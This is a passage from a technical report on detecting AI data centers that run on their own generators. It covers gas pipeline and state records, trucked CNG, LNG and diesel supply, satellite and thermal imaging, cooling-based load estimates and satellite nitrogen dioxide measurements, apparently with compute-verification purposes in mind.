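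Outsiders often depend on press releases. In February 2025, Energy Transfer announced that its Oasis Pipeline would provide up to 450,000 MMBtu a day to a CloudBurst campus outside San Marcos, according to EnergyNow's *Energy Transfer to Supply Natural Gas to AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). That would be enough gas for about 1.7 GW of simple-cycle turbines or 2.1 GW of engines. The announcement gives the maximum supply, but outsiders have no daily posting that shows when deliveries begin or how much gas the campus uses.

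State records help more with finding pipelines than with measuring the gas they carry. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's pipelines, publishes a list of operators and lines, *Gas Transmission-LNG-UNGS Operators and Systems* (2025). It includes the "Abilene DC 1 Pipeline", a 3.07-mile transmission line belonging to Abilene DC 1, LLC. The same company's name is on an air permit application for the Abilene data center campus, so an analyst could match the pipeline to the turbines. The list does not give the line's diameter or how much gas it carries.

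The Railroad Commission of Texas's notices of new construction often give a pipeline's diameter. Its *2026 Calendar Year Pipeline New Construction Reports* (2026), for example, lists a 22-mile, 36-inch "Chevron Power Lateral" in Pecos and Reeves counties, with work due to start on July 1. A pipe of that size can carry a billion cubic feet a day or more, enough for nearly 4 GW of simple-cycle turbines. The lateral might fuel the 2.7 GW that Chevron has agreed to supply to Microsoft, but the notice does not identify the end user.

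These notices might not reveal a plant next to an existing pipeline, because very few of the listed lines are shorter than a mile. They can also arrive too late for early detection. Gateway Pipeline Company's notice for a line in Ellis County arrived in February 2026 but lists a start date of September 2025.

Customer names are even harder to get. The Railroad Commission of Texas's pipeline tariff report, *GSD* (2025), lists a customer of the Matterhorn Express Pipeline only as "confidential". But the pipeline company has the customer's name and meter readings. A government that could demand those records would know almost as much about a Texas plant as about one on an interstate line.

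### Gas utilities and shared delivery points

Many smaller plants buy gas from a local distribution company, the utility that serves homes and businesses. The interstate pipeline then posts only the total it delivers to the utility, usually at the edge of a town.

A 100 MW plant with simple-cycle turbines uses about as much gas as 150,000 average American homes. That would overwhelm a small town's normal pattern of demand, but in a large city, changes in demand caused by weather could hide it, especially in winter. Summer is the best time to look, because homes need little gas then but a data center still runs day and night. A 10 MW plant would be hard to detect except in the smallest systems.

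The gas utility's bills would solve the problem because they show how much gas each large customer uses, much as an electric utility's bills would show electricity use for a site on the grid. The public cannot usually see them, but a state utility commission may have files on special contracts or new mains for a large customer. The federal bypass notice helps if a site in the utility's territory buys directly from an interstate pipeline instead.

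Several large customers can also share one delivery point. If one is a grid power plant that reports its hourly fuel use to EPA, the analyst can subtract that plant's gas from the total. If the others are factories, the analyst may only be able to look for a sudden, lasting increase that coincides with construction at the suspected site. The increase would show roughly how large the new load is but would not prove which customer caused it.

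### Gas taken directly from wells

A power plant in an oil or gas field can burn gas that never enters a transmission line. The gas may come straight from a well or from gathering lines, which carry raw gas from many wells to a processing plant. Neither source appears in FERC's delivery data.

Small sites can run on gas straight from wells more easily than large ones. A 10 MW plant needs 2.6 million cubic feet a day, which one good well can supply. A 100 MW plant needs ten times as much, and output from shale wells falls steeply in the first year, so the operator would have to keep connecting new wells. Raw gas may also contain water, heavy liquids or toxic hydrogen sulfide. Removing them takes tanks and treatment equipment that an analyst can see from above.

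State production records are the best place to look. Well operators generally report how much gas they produce each month, and in many states how much they sell, use on site or flare (burn off as waste). An unusual rise in on-site use, or a fall in flaring without a matching rise in sales, could mean that someone has started generating power, or that the operator has installed compressors or electric drilling equipment. Gathering lines appear in the Texas construction notices too, but there are so many that one serving a private plant would be hard to recognize.

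### Countries without public pipeline data

Many governments do not publish gas deliveries by customer, and national totals are too coarse to reveal a single site. A 1 GW site with simple-cycle turbines would burn about 2.7 billion cubic meters a year. China uses more than 400 billion, so the site would account for less than 1%.

A foreign analyst can still look for the pipe's route in satellite images. Crews usually clear a strip 20 to 30 meters wide to lay a large pipe, which is two or three pixels across in free images with 10-meter resolution. The scar may disappear from farmland within a year or two but can last much longer in desert. In forest, operators keep the route clear of trees so that they can reach the pipe. The scar may lead directly to the plant, but water and oil pipes leave similar scars, and a connection of only a few hundred meters may leave almost no visible trace.

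Meter stations and valves at the surface can help confirm that a line carries gas. Compressor stations, which push gas along a transmission line, are larger and easier to find, but a short lateral may not need one. A new compressor station upstream suggests that the line is carrying more gas, but doesn't show which customer wants it. Compressor stations can also be mistaken for small private power plants, because many use gas turbines or large piston engines.

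## Fuel delivered by truck and rail

A site without a pipeline can get its fuel by road or rail. Trucks carry natural gas either as compressed natural gas (CNG) in high-pressure cylinders or as liquefied natural gas (LNG) in insulated tanks. LNG is kept at about −162°C and takes up roughly one six-hundredth of the gas's normal volume. Diesel needs only an ordinary tanker. Whichever fuel the plant uses, it burns it around the clock, so deliveries can't stop for long.

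### Truckloads and rail cars

The next table assumes that simple-cycle turbines burn the gas and piston engines burn the diesel. The CNG figure is the nominal capacity of a 40-foot module, from the manufacturer's data sheet, Hexagon Agility's *Mobile Pipeline TITAN* (2026). The other capacities are typical for the United States and depend mostly on weight limits.

| Loads per day | Capacity of one load | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW |
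|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel by truck | 7,500 gallons | 2.4 | 24 | 244 |
| LNG by truck | 10,000 gallons | 3.1 | 31 | 311 |
| CNG by truck | 448,200 cubic feet | 5.7 | 57 | 573 |
| Diesel by rail | 30,000 gallons | 0.6 | 6 | 61 |
| LNG by rail | 30,000 gallons | 1.0 | 10 | 104 |

Gas engines would need about a fifth fewer loads than turbines.

CNG takes more than twice as many trucks as diesel because the cylinders are heavy and the gas is light. A full 40-foot module weighs 50,000 pounds, of which only 20,400 is gas. Hexagon Agility's newest module holds 13% more, which would reduce the 100 MW site's deliveries to about 51 a day. But a trailer cannot deliver all its gas, because the flow stops once the pressure inside falls to the level the plant needs. Hexagon Agility's *X-STORE ADR Gas Modules* (2024) states that the delivered volume will vary. If a tenth of the gas stayed in each 40-foot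 module, the 100 MW site would need 64 loads a day.

Rail suits very large plants better. A 100-car train of diesel would run the 1 GW site for about 39 hours. Railroads can handle this much fuel, since a coal power station of the same size takes roughly a trainload a day. The LNG row is mostly theoretical in the United States, where a federal court in 2025 struck down a rule allowing LNG in rail tank cars. Hexagon Agility lists its CNG modules for transport by truck and ship only.

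### A week without deliveries

Snow, a strike or a breakdown at the supplier can interrupt deliveries, so a careful operator would store some fuel on site. Storing enough for a week would take:

| | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | 128,000 gallons | 1.3 million gallons | 13 million gallons |
| LNG | 218,000 gallons | 2.2 million gallons | 22 million gallons |
| CNG | 40 trailers | 400 trailers | 4,000 trailers |

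Diesel is by far the easiest to store. One steel tank about 23 meters across and 12 meters high would hold a week's supply for the 100 MW site. Storing a week of LNG for the same site would take about 27 insulated tanks of 80,000 gallons each. At 1 GW, a week of LNG would fill about half of one large tank at an import terminal.

Storing a week of CNG is unrealistic except at a small site. A 100 MW site would need 400 trailers to do it, almost half the fleet of Certarus, the largest CNG trucking company in North America. Certarus has 879 trailers, according to Quartr's *Superior Plus*. A CNG site will therefore depend on daily deliveries.

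### The Certarus contracts

Certarus compresses gas at supply hubs and trucks it to customers that have no pipeline. It won its first data center contract in September 2025, to fuel about 50 MW of generation until the site's pipeline connection was ready. In May 2026, it announced a contract to be the main gas supplier for a 60 MW data center near Salt Lake City, Utah. Certarus said deliveries would begin that month from a new hub southeast of the city and continue until permanent infrastructure was in place. It did not disclose the customer, daily volume, end date or number of trailers.

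At full output, a 60 MW plant would burn about 13,000 MMBtu of fuel a day with gas engines or 16,000 with simple-cycle turbines. That is 25 to 34 truckloads, depending on the generators and the size of the trailers.

Superior Plus, the Canadian parent of Certarus, describes a larger contract in *Superior Announces Significant Data Center Growth at Certarus*. Certarus will use about 200 trailers to fuel about 135 MW for two and a half years from mid-2027, and the agreement should bring in more than $300 million. The plant would need 56 to 78 loads a day at full output, so each trailer would make a round trip about every three days. Many of the trailers would be on the road or refilling at any moment, so the site probably could not run for more than a day or two without deliveries.

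At the same ratio, the Utah site would need about 90 trailers, though a nearby hub could reduce that number because each trailer would return sooner. A 1 GW site would need almost 1,500, far more than Certarus owns and about two-thirds of the roughly 2,200 modules Hexagon Agility has in use worldwide.

The revenue also suggests that the 135 MW contract is for nearly continuous use. If the plant ran at full output throughout, Certarus would earn roughly $9 to $11 per MMBtu, compared with operating costs of $7.58 per MMBtu in the first quarter of 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Superior Plus Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). On the same call, executives said that Certarus had signed six data center contracts since September, together worth more than $350 million. The 135 MW contract leaves little more than $50 million of that for the other five. At the same rate per megawatt, fueling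 60 MW for one year would cost about $53 million. Certarus therefore probably expected the Utah contract to last well under a year, or the site to use much less than 60 MW for most of it.

Such expectations can be wrong. A quarter later, Superior Plus (2026) told investors that several of its early data center projects had run past their original end dates.

Trucked gas costs more than pipeline gas, but an AI company can afford it. The 135 MW contract comes to about $0.9 million per megawatt per year, less than a tenth of the $10–12 million per megawatt that an AI data center can earn in a year. Diesel at an assumed $4 a gallon would cost about $2.7 million per megawatt per year. High fuel costs alone are therefore not enough reason to dismiss a suspected site.

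### Suppliers and loading hubs

Truck deliveries involve more people than a pipeline does. If each driver made two round trips per shift, a 100 MW site using CNG would need about 29 drivers a day, drawn from a pool of around 40 to allow for days off. All of them would know the address, and not all would work for the supplier, because Certarus has been hiring more outside trucking companies as its volumes grow.

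The supplier knows much more. Certarus included real-time equipment monitoring in its first data center contract, so its records could show almost continuously how much gas the site is using. A regulator could demand these records, as it could a generator lessor's.

Equipment orders can become public too. In July 2026, Hexagon Composites' *Hexagon Agility receives significant order from Certarus for Mobile Pipeline modules* (2026) disclosed the manufacturer's largest order to date for CNG modules, worth about $100 million. European securities law required Hexagon Composites to publish the notice, which names the buyer and mentions large data centers but doesn't give their locations. Deliveries were due to begin in the third quarter of 2026, with most of the modules arriving over the following 12 months, which fits the mid-2027 start of the 135 MW contract.

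Trucking gas a long way is expensive, so an investigator could use a new hub to narrow the search further, to likely customers nearby. Dale Winger, the president of Certarus, told analysts that the 60 MW contract gave the Utah hub enough steady demand to open. The Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute's *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026) reports seven data centers under construction in the state, with 1,700 MW of their 2,600 MW behind the meter or off-grid. Following trucks from the hub would quickly show which of them were receiving gas.

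The analyst can also look for the hub's gas supply in pipeline data. If the hub draws from an interstate pipeline through its own delivery point, the public postings would show an extra 13,000 to 16,000 dekatherms a day. The increase would give only an upper limit on the data center's gas use, because a hub also serves other customers. The Utah hub was already among the busiest of Certarus's 23 hubs by the second-quarter earnings call.

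### Tax and safety records

Fuel tax records are more useful for diesel than for natural gas. American suppliers add red dye to diesel that is exempt from highway tax, including fuel for generators. Terminal operators report their shipments to the Internal Revenue Service every month. A terminal that began selling an extra 183,000 gallons of dyed diesel a day, enough for 100 MW, might attract attention. But the reports identify the company that collected the fuel and rarely where it was burned. CNG for a stationary generator leaves no comparable record because the federal fuel tax applies to vehicles.

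Safety records are better at locating a site. American facilities that store more than 10,000 pounds of most hazardous chemicals must report them each year to state and local emergency officials, and the public can request the reports. The threshold equals about 1,400 gallons of diesel, less than two hours' supply for a 10 MW plant, but an ordinary data center with backup generators also exceeds it. A large LNG inventory would be more unusual. CNG may not appear in the reports, even though one module holds twice the threshold, because officials may treat a parked trailer as still in transit.

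Carriers of hazardous materials must also keep shipping papers that list the product, quantity and destination. Railroads keep a similar document, called a waybill, for each car. Federal regulators collect a sample of waybills, but the public version gives locations only as broad regions. These records would help an investigator who already suspects a site far more than someone searching a whole country, who would have no practical way to read them all.

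### Fuel equipment in satellite images

Above-ground diesel tanks are easy to see from overhead. They are usually round and stand inside a low wall built to contain spills. Grid-connected data centers often keep a day or two of diesel for emergencies, so the tanks alone are weak evidence of off-grid power. Frequent refilling is better evidence, because backup generators normally run for only a few hours a month.

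LNG equipment is more distinctive. Besides insulated tanks, a site needs vaporizers, which warm the liquid into gas. Many are rows of tall, finned metal towers that draw heat from the air, and they can be covered in frost or surrounded by fog while running. Factories without a gas pipeline use the same equipment, so an analyst still has to estimate its capacity.

CNG is the hardest of the three to recognize. The 40-foot module is almost exactly the size of a shipping container, and a line of them could be mistaken for a freight yard. At full output, a 100 MW turbine plant empties a module about every 25 minutes, so several would normally be connected to the plant's pressure-reduction equipment while others waited. A few trailers could equally belong to a truck depot, since Certarus now fuels natural gas trucks at their owners' yards, typically with two trailers on site.

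A single image cannot show how often trucks arrive. An analyst would need images from different days, or a camera or traffic counter on the access road. Even these can mislead if the site stores a lot of fuel. Canada's northern diamond mines receive most of a year's diesel in about two months, over a winter road built on frozen lakes, so a traffic count in August would find almost no fuel deliveries to a mine running at full power.

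A government hiding its own project could withhold the tax reports, shipping papers, safety files and hub meter readings, and use military drivers. Foreign analysts would still see surface tanks, vaporizers, trailer yards and rail sidings in satellite images, but they would lack the documents that explain them. In some countries, they would also have to distinguish the project's deliveries from more ordinary LNG traffic. China trucks tens of millions of tons of LNG a year to factories and filling stations, while a 100 MW turbine plant would burn less than 0.2 million tons a year.

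### How large a plant blends in

A 10 MW plant needs two to six truckloads of fuel a day. A busy highway truck stop may receive that many diesel tankers, and a factory without a pipeline can easily use as much gas, so road traffic alone would probably not lead an investigator to a plant this small.

In oilfields, gas trailers are weaker evidence of a data center because fracking crews use them too. These crews are among Certarus's main customers, and one with electric pumps can draw 20–30 MW, about as much as a small data center. A crew also needs truckloads of sand and equipment, so a stream of gas trailers is not unusual. But a crew usually moves on within weeks. Allan MacDonald, chief executive of Superior Plus, described this work as short and transactional, in contrast with the longer data center contracts. An investigator in an oil region would therefore look for gas trailers that kept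 going to the same address after the crews had left.

Fuel deliveries probably start to look unusual when a plant generates about 30 to 50 MW, enough to power roughly 23,000 to 38,000 H100s. A plant that size would need 7 to 12 diesel tankers, 9 to 16 loads of LNG, or 17 to 29 loads of CNG every day for months. Few businesses other than large mines, airports, fuel depots and power plants take that much fuel at one address.

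This range is a judgment based on the delivery arithmetic and a handful of contracts, and it could be off by a factor of two or three in either direction. Nobody appears to have tested whether observers can distinguish a data center's fuel deliveries from ordinary truck traffic. A 100 MW plant beside a port or refinery might go unnoticed, while neighbors on a quiet rural road might complain about the trucks serving 10 MW. The range applies only to observers who can watch the road or question suppliers. In a wide-area search using only satellites, detection depends on spotting tanks and trailer yards, and the smallest detectable plant is probably closer to 100 MW.

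## Looking for generators and waste heat in imagery

An analyst with no access to orders, permits or fuel records can still look for the generators. Generators that burn fuel need a lot of air, so operators usually put them in a yard beside the data halls, where a satellite or aircraft can photograph them. Optical images show what equipment is on the site, and thermal images, which record infrared radiation from warm surfaces, can sometimes show whether it is running.

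### Recognizing a power plant from above

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and an analyst usually needs several pixels across an object to identify it. A turbine trailer 15 meters long and 3 meters wide would cover about 30 by 6 pixels at a resolution of 50 cm. In the free 10-meter images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, its area would be less than half that of one pixel.

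The next table draws on the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which describes features an analyst can identify at 50 cm resolution or better, and on Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The rows for trailers, radiators and gas metering yards are estimates based on the usual size of the equipment.

| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed |
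|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and new buildings | Bare soil, then a large pale roof | 10 m |
| Turbine trailers | Neat rows of long units facing the same way | 50 cm to count them |
| Air intakes | Square gray structures beside the turbines | 50 cm |
| Exhaust stacks | Circles, often with long shadows | 50 cm |
| Engine radiators | Flat boxes with rows of fans | 30 cm |
| Gas metering yard | Small fenced plot with pipes rising from the ground | 30–50 cm |
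| Switchgear and transformers | Gray lot with steel frames and large boxes | 50 cm |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large fans | 50 cm |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with many small fans | 30 cm |

Turbines are fairly easy to distinguish from backup generators because they are larger and have round stacks and separate air intakes. Piston engines are harder to distinguish because many gas engines come in containers that look much like the diesel backup units beside ordinary data centers. An analyst could therefore mistake a main power plant for emergency equipment. A nearby gas metering yard would suggest continuous use, as would engines that are warm in several thermal images taken weeks apart.

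A substation is weak evidence for or against a site generating its own power. Epoch AI expects nearly every data center with private generation to connect to the grid eventually, and even an off-grid plant needs transformers. A high-voltage line leaving the site is a better clue, though the cable may run underground. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be inside a building.

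### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Analysts can use cooling equipment to make a second estimate of the computing load, which is useful because a generator count includes spare and idle machines. Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that his group focuses on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power.

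Epoch AI first identifies the type of cooling unit, then counts the units and their fans. It estimates each unit's capacity from a statistical model built on the specifications of hundreds of products. The remaining steps are:

- Computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total site power = computing power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE is power usage effectiveness at maximum load. Epoch AI assumes it is 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

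One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit implies. Each fan accounts for about 15 MW of that, so miscounting by one fan would cause an error larger than the load of a 10 MW site.

Epoch AI estimates that its figures for computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Its model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence, such as chip counts. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so errors at new sites could be larger.

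Misidentifying the equipment causes much worse errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for the building. The model also does not cover Amazon's standard data halls, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of chips.

Comparing the cooling equipment with the generators can show what share of its power a site could generate itself. If the cooling suggests a 300 MW load and the yard contains 50 MW of turbines, most of the power must come from somewhere else. If the two roughly match and no power line reaches the site, it is probably off-grid. Both figures are capacities, so neither shows how much power the site is using on a given day.

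### Imagery of Colossus and Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists tested these methods on xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis. From the cooling equipment, it estimated a total load of 200–500 MW, a range that includes the published capacity of 300 MW. It also found a substation about the same size as one the local utility had labeled as 150 MW, and inferred that this substation's capacity was also 150 MW. The utility's announced plan to supply another 150 MW supports this.

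In an image from October 19, 2025, the study counted 12 gas turbines, three fewer than the permit allowed. Aerial photography had shown 35 at the site earlier that year. The October count is good evidence that the fleet had shrunk, but a single optical image cannot show how many of the remaining turbines were running.

The study's other case was a data center that Khazna, a Gulf developer, was building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each. It announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the previous day showed disturbed soil inside a new perimeter.

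Khazna's next announcement was less accurate. On April 21, 2025, it said the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, images from May and June showed foundation work still under way, and the visible metal framework was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

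Khazna also changed the opening date, first saying the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025 and later giving December 2026 for the first phase. An analyst with dated images could have seen early on that the first date was unrealistic.

Images taken during construction, before the roof is on, can be more informative than later ones because they may show how the floor is laid out for rows of racks. But at both sites, the analyst already knew where to look. According to the study, optical imagery is a poor way to find data centers from scratch because the buildings can look too much like other large ones. The study covers only sites of at least 50–100 MW.

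### Clymer's data center classifier

Software might find sites that a human searcher would miss. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above 10 MW, based on one attempt at such software, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025). They report that the program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

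Koopmanschap and Barten do not describe the program's design or say how many large data centers were in the sample. The number matters because if the program found 10 out of 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, compared with about 6% if it found 50 out of 50.

The four failures prove little either. A program that detected half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The largest site missed was 3.2 MW, so the results don't show that detection starts to fail at 10 MW rather than at, say, 5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis and that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort.

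A high success rate on known data centers also doesn't measure how often a program flags other buildings by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, searching a million commercial and industrial buildings would produce 1,000 false leads.

Detection should get harder somewhere near 10 MW, because a data center of that size can fit in a building too small to usually have a large cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10 MW can fit in about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1 MW, a data center typically uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. At 0.1 MW, it fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

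This argument is weaker for recent AI sites because even some of the largest, including Stargate Abilene, use air-cooled chillers. But private generation helps the analyst, because a 10 MW off-grid site would have about five large engines as well as its cooling equipment, and few buildings of that size have both. Clymer's results, as reported, do not show whether including generators would improve detection.

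All these results are for data centers that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think a search can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10–100 MW, if their operators actively conceal them.

### How a hot exhaust disappears in a large pixel

Infrared imaging is limited as a way to find hidden computers because each thermal pixel records the average radiation from everything inside it, although Wasil and colleagues called the method particularly promising. The American Landsat satellites provide free thermal images, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) notes that their pixels are 100 meters wide.

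Consider a turbine stack 3 meters across, with an opening at 500°C and surroundings at 27°C. At the wavelengths Landsat uses, the opening emits about 17 times as much radiation per square meter as the ground:

- 7 square meters of opening ÷ 10,000 square meters = 0.07% of the pixel
- 0.07% × 16 times the normal radiation, as extra = about 1.1% more radiation from the pixel
- 1.1% more radiation = an apparent warming of about 0.8°C

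Five such stacks in one pixel would add about 4°C. On a sunny morning, a dark roof can easily be that much warmer than the grass beside it, so a 100 MW plant might not stand out from an ordinary warehouse.

SatVu, a British company, takes thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels, so the same stack opening would fill more than half a pixel. Its camera also works at shorter infrared wavelengths, where the contrast is much greater. At 4 micrometers, a surface at 500°C emits roughly 1,500 times as much as one at 27°C. Reflected sunlight can interfere during the day, and the camera is less suited to measuring exact temperatures, but neither problem should prevent an analyst from recognizing a row of hot stacks at night.

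Chillers are harder to detect because they may blow out air only 10 or 15°C warmer than the surroundings. An off-grid site with turbines should therefore be easier to spot in a sharp thermal image than a grid-connected site with the same computing load.

An analyst can't calculate the load in megawatts from a thermal image without knowing the airflow. Most waste heat leaves in moving air or exhaust gas, while the camera mainly records the temperature of surfaces. A faster fan can remove more heat while keeping its chiller cooler.

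### Landsat, SatVu and drones

In a poster for HAQAST, a NASA applied-science team, Friedland and Holloway showed that the QTS Atlanta 1 data center was visibly warmer than its surroundings in Landsat images from the first half of 2022. They did not estimate its load, and sunlight and roofing material can make any large building warm. The writer Andy Masley makes a similar objection to a study that linked data centers to hotter land. He calculates that the data centers' exhaust heat could account for at most 1% of the warming the study implied.

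Drones and aircraft can get much closer than satellites, though a government can prohibit drone flights. In March 2026, the analytics firm SynMax flew a thermal drone over a 50 MW data hall in Vineland, New Jersey, that had a reported start date of October 2025. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports that the rooftop cooling units were installed but uniformly cold, so the hall was not running. An optical image could have shown the same units and suggested that the hall was running.

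SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*. HotSat-2 launched on March 30, 2026, and SatVu released its first images in May. One showed a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced that it was making products from domestic crude, according to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026).

SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of HotSat-2's commercial service on June 29. The satellite passes overhead around noon, when the sun has heated roofs and pavement, but it can also take images at night. SatVu planned to launch HotSat-3 later in 2026 and eventually have ten satellites, which could pass over a site up to 20 times a day, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*.

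Another company, Hydrosat (2026), announced its Osiris satellites in September 2026. It plans for them to combine high-resolution thermal imaging with broad coverage and daily visits, which would make them better suited to searching wide areas than to examining one site at a time.

### The Rockdale bitcoin mine

The best-known thermal image of a large computing site shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) released it in December and said it showed which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active. SatVu did not name the mine, but it is probably the one owned by Riot Platforms. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* gives that mine's capacity as 700 MW, the largest in the country.

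SatVu described the activity as near real time, but Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* confirms that the image came from HotSat-1. That satellite had failed two years before the release, so the image could not show what the mine was doing in late 2025.

The image is good evidence that 3.5-meter pixels can distinguish warm equipment from cold within a large site. An analyst could use such images to tell whether a new building had started up, or to estimate roughly what share of a site was in use. If half the chillers were cold, for example, the load would probably be well below the maximum.

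SatVu's thermal image of the Rockdale bitcoin mine is much weaker evidence that satellites can measure power. SatVu gave no estimate in megawatts and did not compare the image with the mine's electricity use in anything it published. That comparison would be a useful test because a grid-connected mine has meter readings. At 700 MW, Rockdale is also an easy target, and the image does not show how small a site could be before its heat became hard to recognize. A thermal image also could not distinguish bitcoin mining from AI.

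### Roofed and underground plants

A roof hides trailers and engines, but many ordinary engine plants are indoors too. An analyst would look for rows of stacks, large air vents and radiators on or beside the building. Generators are harder to count if several share a stack. The exhaust still contains gases that other satellites may be able to measure.

Putting the whole site underground would hide more, but air would still have to enter and heat would have to leave. The 100 MW site with simple-cycle turbines releases about 190 MW of heat in its exhaust. Carrying away that much heat at 500°C takes roughly 350 kg of exhaust a second, so the turbines need about 300 cubic meters of fresh air every second.

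Cooling the computers takes far more air. Removing their 100 MW of heat with air that warms by 15°C would take about 5,500 cubic meters a second. If the air moved at 5 meters a second, the intakes would need a total area of about 1,100 square meters, compared with 60 for the turbines. The outlets would need at least the same area.

Cooling towers need less air because they evaporate water, but this site's towers would evaporate almost a million gallons a day and could produce visible clouds in cold weather.

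Heat released into deep water is harder to find. Researchers have used satellites to track warm water up to 100 km from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant, which has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and discharges at the surface. Teague and colleagues calculate that an underwater data center releasing 150–200 MW on the seabed 35 meters down would usually warm the surface by less than its natural variation. Any generators supplying the data center would still need air.

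Construction may be the best time to detect an underground plant. Digging a cavern 10 meters high with a one-hectare floor would mean removing 100,000 cubic meters of rock, and the spoil heap could be visible even in free images. But mines and road tunnels also produce spoil, and a large mine can have ventilation fans that move several hundred cubic meters of air a second. Scher and Thiergart suggest geophysical methods, but note that these may not distinguish a data center from other underground construction.

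Teague and colleagues consider underground sites a more likely way to evade a treaty than underwater ones because technicians can reach the equipment. They also think underground sites may be easier to detect once built.

### Clouds and the cost of a wide-area search

Clouds block both optical and thermal imaging. The Center for Progressive Reform (2026), which teaches community groups to monitor data centers with Sentinel-2, uses a 30-day window to find an image with little cloud. Crews can install trailer-mounted turbines in days, so an analyst may see the turbines without knowing exactly when they arrived.

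Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. An analyst can compare radar images from repeated passes to find ground that has changed, a method that Carnegie Corporation of New York describes as coherent change detection. It could reveal excavation or new equipment, but not whether a generator was hot.

Sharp images of a whole region are expensive. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices of about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Imaging all of Texas once would cost more than $10 million even at the lowest price, and the analyst would need new images later to find changes.

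*Global Renewables Watch* (2025) mapped solar farms and onshore wind turbines worldwide, so a global search for energy equipment is possible. The map required many labeled examples, heavy computing and work to remove false positives. Data centers would be harder to map because they are fewer and vary more in appearance. Gas compressor stations, factories and small public power plants could all produce false leads in a search for private generators, so someone must examine the results.

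Epoch AI's catalog shows how much a search can find with help from other sources. By December 3, 2026, it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 15% in November 2025, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI usually starts with news, company announcements or databases. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

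Searchers can also use gas infrastructure to narrow the search area. A strip 2 km wide along 5,000 km of pipeline covers 10,000 square kilometers, so one set of images would cost about $150,000 at the lowest price. That search would miss plants supplied by truck or by a longer branch line. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images to be most useful when combined with visits to suspect sites, where inspectors could check what the generators are powering.

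## Measuring nitrogen dioxide from satellites

Satellites can measure the nitrogen dioxide (NO2) in a power plant's exhaust even if the generators are under a roof. The data are free and cover most of the world, and no operator or government has to grant access. NO2 lasts only a few hours in the lower atmosphere, so high readings are usually close to the source.

The best test so far is the turbine fleet at Southaven, Mississippi, which powers the Colossus 2 data center. Two research teams studied it in 2026 and found a clear increase in NO2, but one team's estimate of the fleet's emissions is four times the other's.

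### From sunlight to a column

The satellite carries a spectrometer, which splits the sunlight reflected from Earth into narrow bands of color. NO2 absorbs some wavelengths of violet and blue light more than others, and this leaves a recognizable pattern in the light. TROPOMI, a European instrument, uses wavelengths of 405 to 465 nanometers, according to *Satellites capture socioeconomic disruptions during the 2022 full-scale war in Ukraine*. Software then turns each pixel's spectrum into a column, the number of NO2 molecules above each square centimeter of ground:

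1. It measures the strength of the pattern, which gives the amount of NO2 along the slanted path that the light took through the air.
2. It subtracts the NO2 in the stratosphere, far above any power plant.
3. It divides the rest by an air mass factor, which converts the slanted path into a vertical one and allows for the satellite's weaker sensitivity to gas near the ground.

The air mass factor depends on the altitude of the NO2, which the software takes from a coarse global model. That model does not include new power plants, so the software usually underestimates the NO2 column over them. Kuhlmann, Koene and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal variability of NOx emissions from power plants*, recalculated the factor for individual plumes. In one example, this raised the columns at the plume's center by 30–40%.

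Nitrogen dioxide columns over a city often reach a few quadrillion (10^15) molecules per square centimeter. Around the Southaven site, they averaged 2.24 quadrillion in the spring and early summer of 2024 and 2025, before the turbines arrived.

### From a column to an emission rate

A faint plume rarely stands out in a single image, so researchers rotate many images to align the wind direction and then average them. The plumes reinforce each other, while emissions from nearby roads and factories blur. They also subtract the background, using either the air upwind of the plant or, in a city, the pattern from before the plant opened.

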